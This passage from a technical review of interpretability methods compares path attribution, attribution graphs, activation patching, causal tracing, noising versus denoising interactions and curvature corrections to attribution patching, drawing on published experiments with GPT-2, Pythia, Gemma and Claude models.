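−½ is the average of −1 and 0. In this example it equals the path's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the effect of adding one path over every order in which the paths could be added. Computing Shapley values directly means testing each path with every combination of the others switched on or off, which soon becomes impractical as the number of paths grows.

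Making the scores sum exactly means that a score need not match the result of any experiment. Removing the path from a to c in this state, for example, does not change the output by ½. The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a = 0 and b = 1 instead, b stays at 1 along the whole line, the path through the product contributes −1, and the total for a falls to zero. Each total is correct for its own baseline, so a researcher has to decide which baseline represents the absence of a signal.

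The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ of them. Liu and colleagues find the paths with the largest contributions using a best-first search. The search groups paths that begin with the same sequence of units and computes an upper limit on the size of any contribution in each group. It always splits the group with the highest limit, and it gives each complete path its exact score. When a complete path scores at least as high as every remaining group's limit and every other remaining complete path, it is the largest one remaining. The search could be slow in the worst case, but in their tests the running time grew only in proportion to the number of paths requested, and they ran the 12-layer example on a laptop.

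### Neurons and cells whose paths cancel

Liu and colleagues used the method to explain a "silent" neuron in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The neuron, in the first of three hidden layers, responds to images of the digit 3 but hardly changes the score for "3". Its paths to that score could all be weak, or they could be strong but cancel each other out. Neuron-level scores cannot distinguish these cases because they give only the net effect.

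The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths through the next two layers. On images of 3, its positive and negative paths to the score for "3" almost cancelled, though each side was about as large as when the neuron's net effect was strong, such as its effect on the score for "9". The same analysis found later neurons whose small net effects came from weak paths, so cancellation does not explain every small effect.

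Any such analysis will find some cancellation. Splitting a quantity into finer parts can increase the total size of the positive and negative parts but never reduce it, and an untrained network would also have paths of both signs. Liu and colleagues chose the neuron because it was active and contributed little, so the example does not show how common such neurons are. They also report that the fraction of paths needed to reconstruct the neuron's effects is roughly 100 times smaller than the fraction of later neurons needed. But there are at least 64 times as many paths as neurons, so the two descriptions are similar in length.

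Their other main example is a three-layer convolutional network fitted to recordings from a mouse retina. The network predicts how ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output, fire in response to a natural movie. Each hidden layer has 16 channels, which represent cell types, so 256 channel-to-channel paths lead to each ganglion cell. For the cell they show in detail, the strongest inhibitory paths passed through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. They also became active just as the excitatory paths peaked, which suggests that inhibition in the model sharpens each burst of firing instead of suppressing the cell constantly. Three of the 256 paths were enough to reproduce the cell's receptive field at a firing peak, with a correlation of 0.95.

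Scores for whole channels would not have located this cancellation. But the paths are part of a model whose predictions for this cell correlated at 0.57 with the recorded firing rate, so they are a hypothesis about the retina. Physiologists could test it by blocking the corresponding cells.

### Edges between learned features

The methods so far score a route by its effect on the output. Researchers can also measure the response in a later internal state, which gives them the separate links of a chain. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues consist of such links. Their nodes are the learned features that replace the model's MLP layers, and an edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

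A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s on the prompt, and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to that activation. The input here is the number that t computes before it applies its threshold.

The weight of an edge should include only the direct effect, whereas an ordinary derivative also includes every indirect route. In the toy network from the first section, the derivative of y with respect to a is 7, of which 1 is direct and 6 comes through b. If the edge from a to y had a weight of 7, a graph that also included the edges from a to b and from b to y would count the route through b twice.

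Ameisen and colleagues remove the indirect part with stop-gradients, which treat chosen quantities as constants when computing derivatives. They hold the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scale constant, which leaves only the routes that pass through no other feature. For the prompt being analysed, the edges into a feature then add up exactly to its input, provided the graph includes "error nodes" for whatever the learned features fail to reconstruct.

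The drawback is the one already described for the second-order lens. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which path patching into an induction head's keys would find.

The choice of what to hold constant arises for any set of internal parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) draw attribution graphs between pieces of the network's weight matrices instead of between features. They object that learned features replace the network's layers with functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the results to the original weights. Their algorithm splits each weight matrix of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, trained so that each input needs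 only a few of them. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output nearly unchanged, and a second optimisation searches for the most damaging combinations to train against. Most methods ablate unneeded parts one at a time or all together. Training against the worst combinations should make it harder for two redundant pieces to both pass as unnecessary, the failure that the OR function illustrates.

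### Checking edges against measured changes

An edge in the graph is a prediction that changing one feature should change another by a certain amount. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions by suppressing groups of features and measuring the effect on later features. The graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku calculating 36 + 59 contains one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" also suppressed the later features for "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5", but left the features for the approximate size mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95.

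These tests are lenient in two ways. The attention weights stay frozen at their original values during the intervention, so the tests share the graph's main assumption. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect on the output.

They also computed an influence score for every pair of features by adding up the strengths of all the paths between the two in the graph. The score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. For effects on the output, it predicted ablation results better than direct edges alone, so the indirect paths carry information too. However, the score discards the signs of the edges, in one version by taking absolute values. Two strong paths that cancel, like those of the silent neuron, would therefore count as a strong influence even though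 ablation would have almost no effect.

The most demanding check compared the whole substitute network with the real one after the same perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two networks pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with every further layer. The predicted directions became less accurate gradually, but the predicted sizes could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible, because normalisation in the real model rescales large changes. A single edge between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

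Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, ran a larger test on conversations. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an algorithm that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features, on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. This yields one set of features per turn instead of one per token, which keeps the graphs small. They compared it with an ordinary per-token SAE and a hybrid of the two, all on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

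The interventions tested the 40 edges with the highest weights in each of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. Each intervention added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn, and the change in the target feature was measured. Testing three kinds of features took 36,000 interventions. The predicted and measured changes had the same sign in nearly 100% of cases overall and at least 95% in every graph. Their sizes agreed less well, and least well for the turn-averaged features. The correlations fell as conversations became longer.

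Der and colleagues attribute the decline to higher-order effects, which accumulate over longer texts and which a first-order estimate omits. That is plausible, but the decline could also come from a mismatch between the edge weights and the intervention. An edge's weight includes the source feature's activation and an average over its turn, whereas the intervention adds the same vector to every token regardless of activation or turn length. The weights and the intervention's effects would therefore not be proportional even in a perfectly linear model, and the mismatch could grow in longer conversations, whose turns may vary more in length. The agreement in sign does not have this problem, but it was tested only on the strongest predicted edges, so it would not reveal real influences that have low weights in the graphs.

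### Following an injected concept through later features

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a response through several internal stages. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When they added the vector at layer 37, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials across 500 concepts. It never did so without an injection.

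To find the components responsible, the researchers first replaced the output of one later layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Doing this to the attention layers made little difference. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they patched its activations from an injected run into a run without an injection.

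They then ranked learned features in the MLP layers by their direct contribution to the answers "Yes" and "No". Restoring the 200 features that most favoured "No" to the values they have without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers call these features gates because they are active by default, and the injection has to suppress them before the model can report it. Patching the suppressed values into runs without an injection produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials.

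The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had equally clear direct contributions, but the same interventions on them had almost no effect. Ranking features by direct contribution identified both groups but did not reveal this difference, which appeared only in the measured responses.

The researchers then asked how an injection at layer 37 suppresses a gate in layer 45. They searched the layers between for features whose activity grows with the strength of the injection and whose output opposes the gate's input. They found hundreds of thousands, which they call evidence carriers, some specific to a concept and others general. Ablating only the top-ranked carriers barely changed how often the model reported an injection. Ablating all of the strongest gate's carriers raised that gate's activation from around 2,000 to between 3,800 and 5,950 for the six concepts tested, while ablating control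 features left it nearly unchanged. The gate's activation was a much more sensitive measure than the model's answer, so an experiment that recorded only the answer could easily have missed the carriers' effect.

Part of this increase arises because the researchers chose carriers whose ablation raised the gate's activation. The size of the joint effect and the contrast with the controls are better evidence. The chain is also incomplete. Ablating the carriers raised the gate's activation both for "trees", which the model detected in 97% of trials, and for "monuments", which it never detected. Across concepts, the gate's activation had a correlation of only −0.23 with detection.

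The model seems to rely largely on other routes to name the concept. When the researchers made it begin its answer by saying it had detected a thought, it named the right concept in 57.7% of trials, and in 46.2% after they restored the gates. These experiments establish the link from carriers to gate and the link from gates to answer separately. Path patching could test the two together by changing the carriers only as the gates receive them and measuring how much the model's answer changes.

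## What activation patching and causal tracing measure

Unlike path patching, ordinary activation patching recomputes everything after the changed component. The result depends on whether the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt or the corrupted one.

### Mediation analysis in language models

A mediator is a variable on a path from a cause to an outcome. For example, a drug may cause headaches, and the aspirin that patients take for them may also affect their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to gender bias in GPT-2, with a change in the prompt as the cause and a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.

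After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so "he" was 0.14 times as likely as "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised this ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured the part of this change that passes through one component by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting only that component to the value it has when the prompt contains "man" instead.

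For attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and swapped "she" for "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear. They showed that the total equals the sum if changing the component has the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the network runs on. That condition may have been easy to meet here, because the total effect was only a 25% increase in the ratio, and most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small range.

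Neurons behaved differently. Changing all of them together in GPT-2 small increased the ratio by 112 times its original value, but the increases from changing neurons separately added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically, but much of this gap could come from the measure. A ratio of two probabilities is exponential in the logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Many tiny contributions that sum to 4.7 in the logits would multiply the ratio by about 110, although their separate proportional increases would add up to only about 4.7. Whether components appear to interact therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure the output.

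### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses mediation analysis to investigate where a model stores facts. Its method, causal tracing, compares three runs. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state, the residual stream at one token and layer, to its value from the clean run. The score is how much this raises the probability of "Seattle" compared with the corrupted run.

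Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points at the subject's last token when they restored MLP outputs instead of the whole stream, but only 1.6 when they restored attention outputs there.

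They then restored the stream again while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention made no such difference. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token. They later changed facts by editing the weights of one such layer, but whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit is a separate question.

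The peak in the middle layers depends heavily on the noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They tested 145 pairs of facts and restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues had done. The peak near layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it hardly stood out.

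Noise may also stop components from working normally. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" in IOI, duplicate-token head 0.10 largely stopped attending to the first "John" and appeared to harm performance on the task. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, and they do not conclude that noise always exaggerates.

### Four runs and three quantities

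Causal tracing is a form of denoising because it inserts clean activations into a corrupted run. Most methods for finding circuits use noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the relation between denoising and noising from four runs. Each run starts the rest of the network from either the clean or the corrupted input, and takes the component's activation from either input. The last column shows the four runs for the smooth OR function y = a + b − ab, where a is the component, b stands for the rest of the network, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

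| Run | Rest of the network | Component | Output | Value of a + b − ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y₁₁ | 1 |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | Y₁₀ | 1 |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | Y₀₁ | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y₀₀ | 0 |

Noising gives the NIE, denoising gives the PIE, and the INT is the difference between them:

NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

INT = NIE − PIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

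For the OR function, the NIE is 0, the PIE is 1 and the INT is −1. Noising and denoising correctly measure different effects, so noising suggests that a has no effect while denoising suggests that it accounts for the whole change in output.

The total effect, Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, can be split into three parts using the same four outputs. The pure direct effect, PDE = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, is the change in output when everything except the component becomes clean. The total effect then equals PIE + PDE + INT, which for the OR function is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Epidemiologists already had a name for INT, "mediated interaction", and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for it.

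Sometimes the entire effect comes from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act together against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the PDE and the PIE are both zero even though the treatment works.

Causal tracing therefore estimates the PIE, with probability as the output measure and a noised prompt as the corrupted input. A component that contributes only when other components also carry clean information will score close to zero, so the 1.6 points for attention are weak evidence that attention at the subject's last token is unimportant.

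Authors use these names differently. Vig and colleagues' natural indirect effect is the PIE in this notation if the prompt with "man" counts as the clean one. If the prompt with "nurse" is the clean one instead, the same experiment is noising. Exchanging the two prompts turns the PIE into minus the NIE and the NIE into minus the PIE, but leaves the INT unchanged.

### Why any component can have an interaction

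A component's output is added to everything that bypasses it, including the token embedding, the outputs of earlier layers and, for an attention head, the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Later components receive only the sum. A new prompt usually changes both the component's output and the rest of the sum, so the effect of one can depend on the other.

Write z for the stream just after the component in the corrupted run, δ_M for the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B for the same difference in everything that bypasses it. Let Ψ be the function that turns this stream into the output measure. The four runs then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram:

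INT = Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_M) + Ψ(z)

Now make the two changes gradually, so that the stream is z + sδ_M + tδ_B, with s and t each running from 0 to 1. The PIE is the change in Ψ as s goes from 0 to 1 while t stays at 0. The NIE is the same change while t stays at 1. The difference between them comes from the way the slope along s changes as t increases, which is a mixed second derivative. Adding it up over the whole parallelogram gives

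INT = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ δ_Mᵀ H δ_B ds dt = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H is the Hessian of Ψ at each point and H̄ is its average. For the OR function the mixed derivative is −1 everywhere and both changes are 1, which gives −1 again.

The INT is zero if Ψ is affine over the parallelogram, because the Hessian is zero there, or if the new prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. Otherwise, its size is at most the largest curvature in the region times the product of the lengths of the two changes. The bypass carries almost the entire stream, so δ_B can be large even when the component's change is small.

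Normalisation can produce a nonzero INT even when no second component performs the same function. Suppose a head's write adds 2 to the logit difference in the corrupted run. The final normalisation divides the stream by its length, which is twice as great in the clean run. The same write then adds about 1 in the clean run, so the PIE is 2, the NIE is about 1 and the INT is about −1.

Ψ also includes the output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Causal tracing scores, which are probabilities, can therefore contain interactions that a logit difference would not.

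### How far noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by NIE and by PIE, using prompts with unrelated names as the corrupted inputs. The two rankings differed substantially.

The size of this disagreement depends strongly on the choice of corrupted prompt. A prompt with three unrelated names removes the repetition that the task relies on. In Zhang and Nanda's version of symmetric token replacement, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the prompt still repeats a name but the correct answer changes. With this replacement, the INT nearly disappears and the NIE ranking almost matches the PIE ranking. But ranking by NIE then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Patching between two prompts that both repeat a name cannot reveal a component that detects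 whether any name is repeated. Close agreement between noising and denoising therefore doesn't guarantee that either has found the whole mechanism.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt to find out what each component tracks, and changing every relevant variable to confirm a complete circuit. They also say that small changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. This fits the limit on the INT, which is lower when the two prompts produce similar activations.

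The two scores can differ greatly for a single head, such as name mover 9.9. In runs on unrelated names, inserting its clean output raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, the highest PIE of any head. In clean runs, replacing its output with the one from unrelated names lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the 12th-highest NIE. The INT is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head's effect is almost 90% smaller when the rest of the network is clean. Name mover 9.6 has the second-highest PIE, +1.085, but its NIE is −0.473, the third lowest of all 144 heads, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that it harms the task.

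Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, so a natural comparison is to count how many of those heads are in the top 26 on each list. The following counts use the head-by-head values from Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

| Group | Heads in the circuit | In the top 26 by NIE | In the top 26 by PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
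| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 19 | 14 |

Ranking by NIE underrates the heads that write the answer. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Three of them are still in the top 26 by NIE, so noising mostly understates the importance of these heads.

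Few of the components that detect the repeated name rank highly by PIE. S-inhibition head 8.6 has the highest NIE in the network, at +1.214, but ranks 133rd by PIE, at −0.021. S-inhibition heads influence whether the name movers attend to "John" or "Mary". A prompt with three unrelated names normally contains neither, so inserting the clean signal into that run leaves the name movers without either name to attend to.

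Together, the two lists contain 23 of the 26 heads. The other three, the negative name movers and backup head 11.2, rank near the bottom in both cases because they lower the logit difference. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would reveal them.

These counts are probably biased slightly toward noising, because the path patching that Wang and colleagues used to trace the circuit is a form of noising. Heads whose importance shows up only under denoising were therefore less likely to be included in the circuit.

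### What the signs of PIE and INT reveal

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two numbers together separate heads with different roles better than either ranking does.

| Pattern | PIE | INT | Where it mainly occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup compensation | Positive | Negative | Name movers and most backup heads | 9.9: PIE +2.575, INT −2.281 |
| Context-dependent | Near zero | Positive | Duplicate-token, induction, previous-token and S-inhibition heads | 5.5: PIE +0.020, INT +1.062 |
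| Harmful | Negative | Positive | Negative name movers | 10.7: PIE −1.614, INT +0.365 |

A head that behaves like a redundant component contributes less when the rest of the network is clean. A context-dependent head contributes only when the rest is clean. A harmful head lowers the logit difference whether the rest is clean or corrupted, but by less when it is clean.

Some heads do not fit this pattern. Only five of the eight backup heads have a negative INT, and backup head 9.7 has a clearly positive one. The INT of negative name mover 11.10 is only +0.021. Duplicate-token head 0.1 has the signs of a harmful head (PIE −0.142, INT +0.322), but it helps in clean runs (NIE +0.181). The size of each number therefore matters as well as its sign.

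The values are also averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a head's effect on an individual sentence can be quite different from its average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also knew each head's group in advance, so they showed that the signs largely agree with known roles, which is easier than discovering the roles from the signs.

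Heimersheim and Nanda had already explained part of this pattern with AND and OR gates. They describe noising as testing which activations are necessary for a behaviour, and denoising as testing which are sufficient to restore it. In their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising the head, the embedding of "Peace" or the neuron breaks the prediction. Denoising only the head or only the embedding doesn't restore it, because the neuron still lacks its other input. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean activation reflects both words.

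In terms of the four runs, an input to an AND gate has a PIE of 0 and a positive INT, while an input to an OR gate has an NIE of 0 and a negative INT. Induction head 5.5 is close to the AND case, and name mover 9.9 is fairly close to the OR case. Many heads fall in between, such as name mover 10.0, which loses about half of its effect when the rest of the network is clean.

Some heads fit neither gate. Removing name mover 9.6 improves the output, while removing a redundant input to an OR gate may have no effect but cannot improve it. The harmful heads have a positive INT, like the inputs to an AND gate, but they work against the answer. A negative INT does not prove that a head is a backup for the name movers, because three of the four backup heads most like name movers matter barely more after the name movers are ablated than before.

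In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the gate account to the edges of a circuit and add an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then classify edges found only by noising as inputs to AND gates, edges found only by denoising as inputs to OR gates, and edges found by both as inputs to ADDER gates.

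A test of the gate labels on IOI removed one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The edges into an OR gate also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. This supports the idea that OR gates reflect redundancy.

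However, the labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabelled as AND edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but this assumes that the two circuits should be the same size. Combining the two searches produced circuits whose removal harmed task performance more, but these circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better than those from noising alone. INT needs no cut-off because it measures the interaction on a continuous scale. It also covers harmful components, which fit none of the three gate categories.

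### Reporting the interaction instead of removing it

When the NIE mixes a component's own effect with an interaction, experiments that remove or reduce the interaction can also miss relevant heads. Denoising removes the interaction by definition, but it discards the heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing more similar prompts makes the INT small, but noising then misses the induction heads too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that only an exhaustive search over combinations of components is guaranteed to control for interactions, and that such a search is impractical in current models.

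They therefore recommend reporting the INT as a result in its own right. A large INT indicates that a component's importance depends on the prompt, and that choosing the highest-scoring components one by one may miss part of the mechanism. Measuring it takes little extra compute, because once a researcher has the clean and corrupted outputs, getting both the NIE and the PIE takes two patched runs per component instead of one.

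In epidemiology, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that researchers often treat the mediated interaction term as a statistical nuisance when it can describe a real process. One of their examples is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. This effect is pure mediated interaction. High radiation exposure, by contrast, can permanently damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. The distinction matters to doctors because removing the original cause helps only in the first case.

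The induction heads are like the inflammation because their output matters only while the rest of the network is also processing a sentence with a repeated name. Removing the INT would leave almost nothing to measure about them. But the INT compares a component with everything else at once, so it doesn't show which other components are responsible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret it in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function, partly by ablating several heads together. In a network whose functions are spread more evenly across its components, the INT would combine several relationships and be much harder to interpret.

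## Curvature and the error of first-order estimates

Two patched runs per component are practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for every neuron of a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could patch separately when the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla reads a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching replaces all of those runs with estimates from a single gradient. Its usefulness depends on the size of its errors and on whether correcting them takes less compute than the runs it saves.

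### What attribution patching saves

Attribution patching needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, after which each component's score takes only a multiplication and a sum. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that this reduces the computation needed to patch every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000.

The prompt used for the backward pass determines what the score estimates. Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and so estimates the PIE, while Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt and so estimate the NIE.

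On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimates good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads and for most whole layers, but poor for the first MLP layer and the entire residual stream. One reason is that normalisation divides the stream by its length, so the linear estimate leaves out any change along the stream's own direction. Suppose a patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The linear estimate of the normalised stream is (1, 1), which adds the new direction without removing the old one. This error is small for a single head because its output is small compared with the stream and usually almost at right angles to it.

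Nanda recommends using attribution patching to search for important components, then checking the highest scores with real patching. False negatives do more harm than false positives in this procedure, because the check reveals when a high-scoring component is unimportant, but nobody checks the low-scoring ones.

### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

Kramár and colleagues looked for such false negatives in Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes up to 12 billion weights. They found two main causes.

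The first is saturated attention. With everything else fixed, the weight a head gives to one token is an S-shaped function of that token's attention score, nearly flat close to 0 and 1. At a score of 6 relative to the alternatives, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. Lowering the score to −6 reduces the weight to 0.002, so the head almost stops attending to the token, but the gradient predicts a fall of just 0.03.

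Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key. They then multiply the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt pair about cities and countries, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

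The other cause is cancellation between routes. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is ten times too small. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer on one of the two routes breaks the cancellation.

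GradDrop improved the ranks of three neurons in particular. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if indirect effects partly cancelled the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The benefit shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend the full method, AtP\*, mainly for single prompt pairs.

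They also propose a test for components that the ranking has missed. It patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the subsets that include a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper confidence limit on the largest missed effect. The test assumes that effects roughly add up within a subset, which is not true of redundant components.

Unsaturated attention can also hide a component's contribution. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when one token's score falls, the other tokens gain weight. If a head divides its attention between two tokens with identical values, lowering either score leaves the head's output unchanged, so the gradient with respect to each score is zero. As Zhang and Wang describe it, the GIM method of Edin and colleagues removes the term for this redistribution from the backward pass, so its scores include contributions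 that the redistribution would hide. But a real intervention such as activation patching lets the redistribution happen, so GIM estimates a slightly different quantity.

### Correcting for curvature with two backward passes

Zhang and Wang correct for the curvature of the whole network after the component instead of treating particular nonlinearities separately. The true patching effect minus the first-order estimate is

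E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ, with |Φ| ≤ L‖δ‖³/6

where H is the Hessian at the starting activation, Φ is everything of higher order, and L limits how fast the Hessian changes between the two activations. In three model families, this network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based only on the neuron's own function was worse than none.

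Computing the full Hessian would be very expensive, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. Two backward passes are enough:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M and keep the record of how the software calculated it.
2. Form the single number g · δ and differentiate it with respect to the activation. Since δ is constant, the result is Hδ.

Multiplying by δ and halving gives the correction. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

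The second-order correction assumes that the Hessian stays the same throughout the change, so it can make the estimate worse when the patch is large. For example, if y = a⁵ and a falls from 1 to 0, y falls by 1. The first-order estimate of the change is −5. The second derivative at a = 1 is 20, so the correction is ½ × 20 × (−1)² = +10. The corrected estimate is +5, which is further from the true change of −1 and has the wrong sign.

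Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate for a⁵ is −0.85. The error of each step is at most proportional to the cube of its length, or 1/K³, and there are K steps, so the bound on the total error shrinks as 1/K²:

|E_K| ≤ L‖δ‖³/(6K²)

To decide which components need correcting, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

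R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

which is the size of the second-order correction relative to the first-order estimate. Near 0, the estimate is probably sound. Near 1, curvature could cancel it or change its sign. They propose screening every component with attribution patching, flagging those with a score above a threshold, and correcting only the flagged ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

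It is doubtful that this procedure saves compute. The numerator of R is twice the size of the one-step correction, so computing the score for every component already involves computing every one-step correction. Flagging saves compute only when the next stage takes more compute than the one-step correction, such as the multi-step version or a real patch.

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads on 14 combinations of model and task, using models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The tasks were IOI, factual recall and "greater-than", in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping a name, and the other prompts by replacing one token with a random one. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest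 true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table also gives results for Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient at several points along the path from one activation to the other.

| Task | Model | First-order | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
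| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
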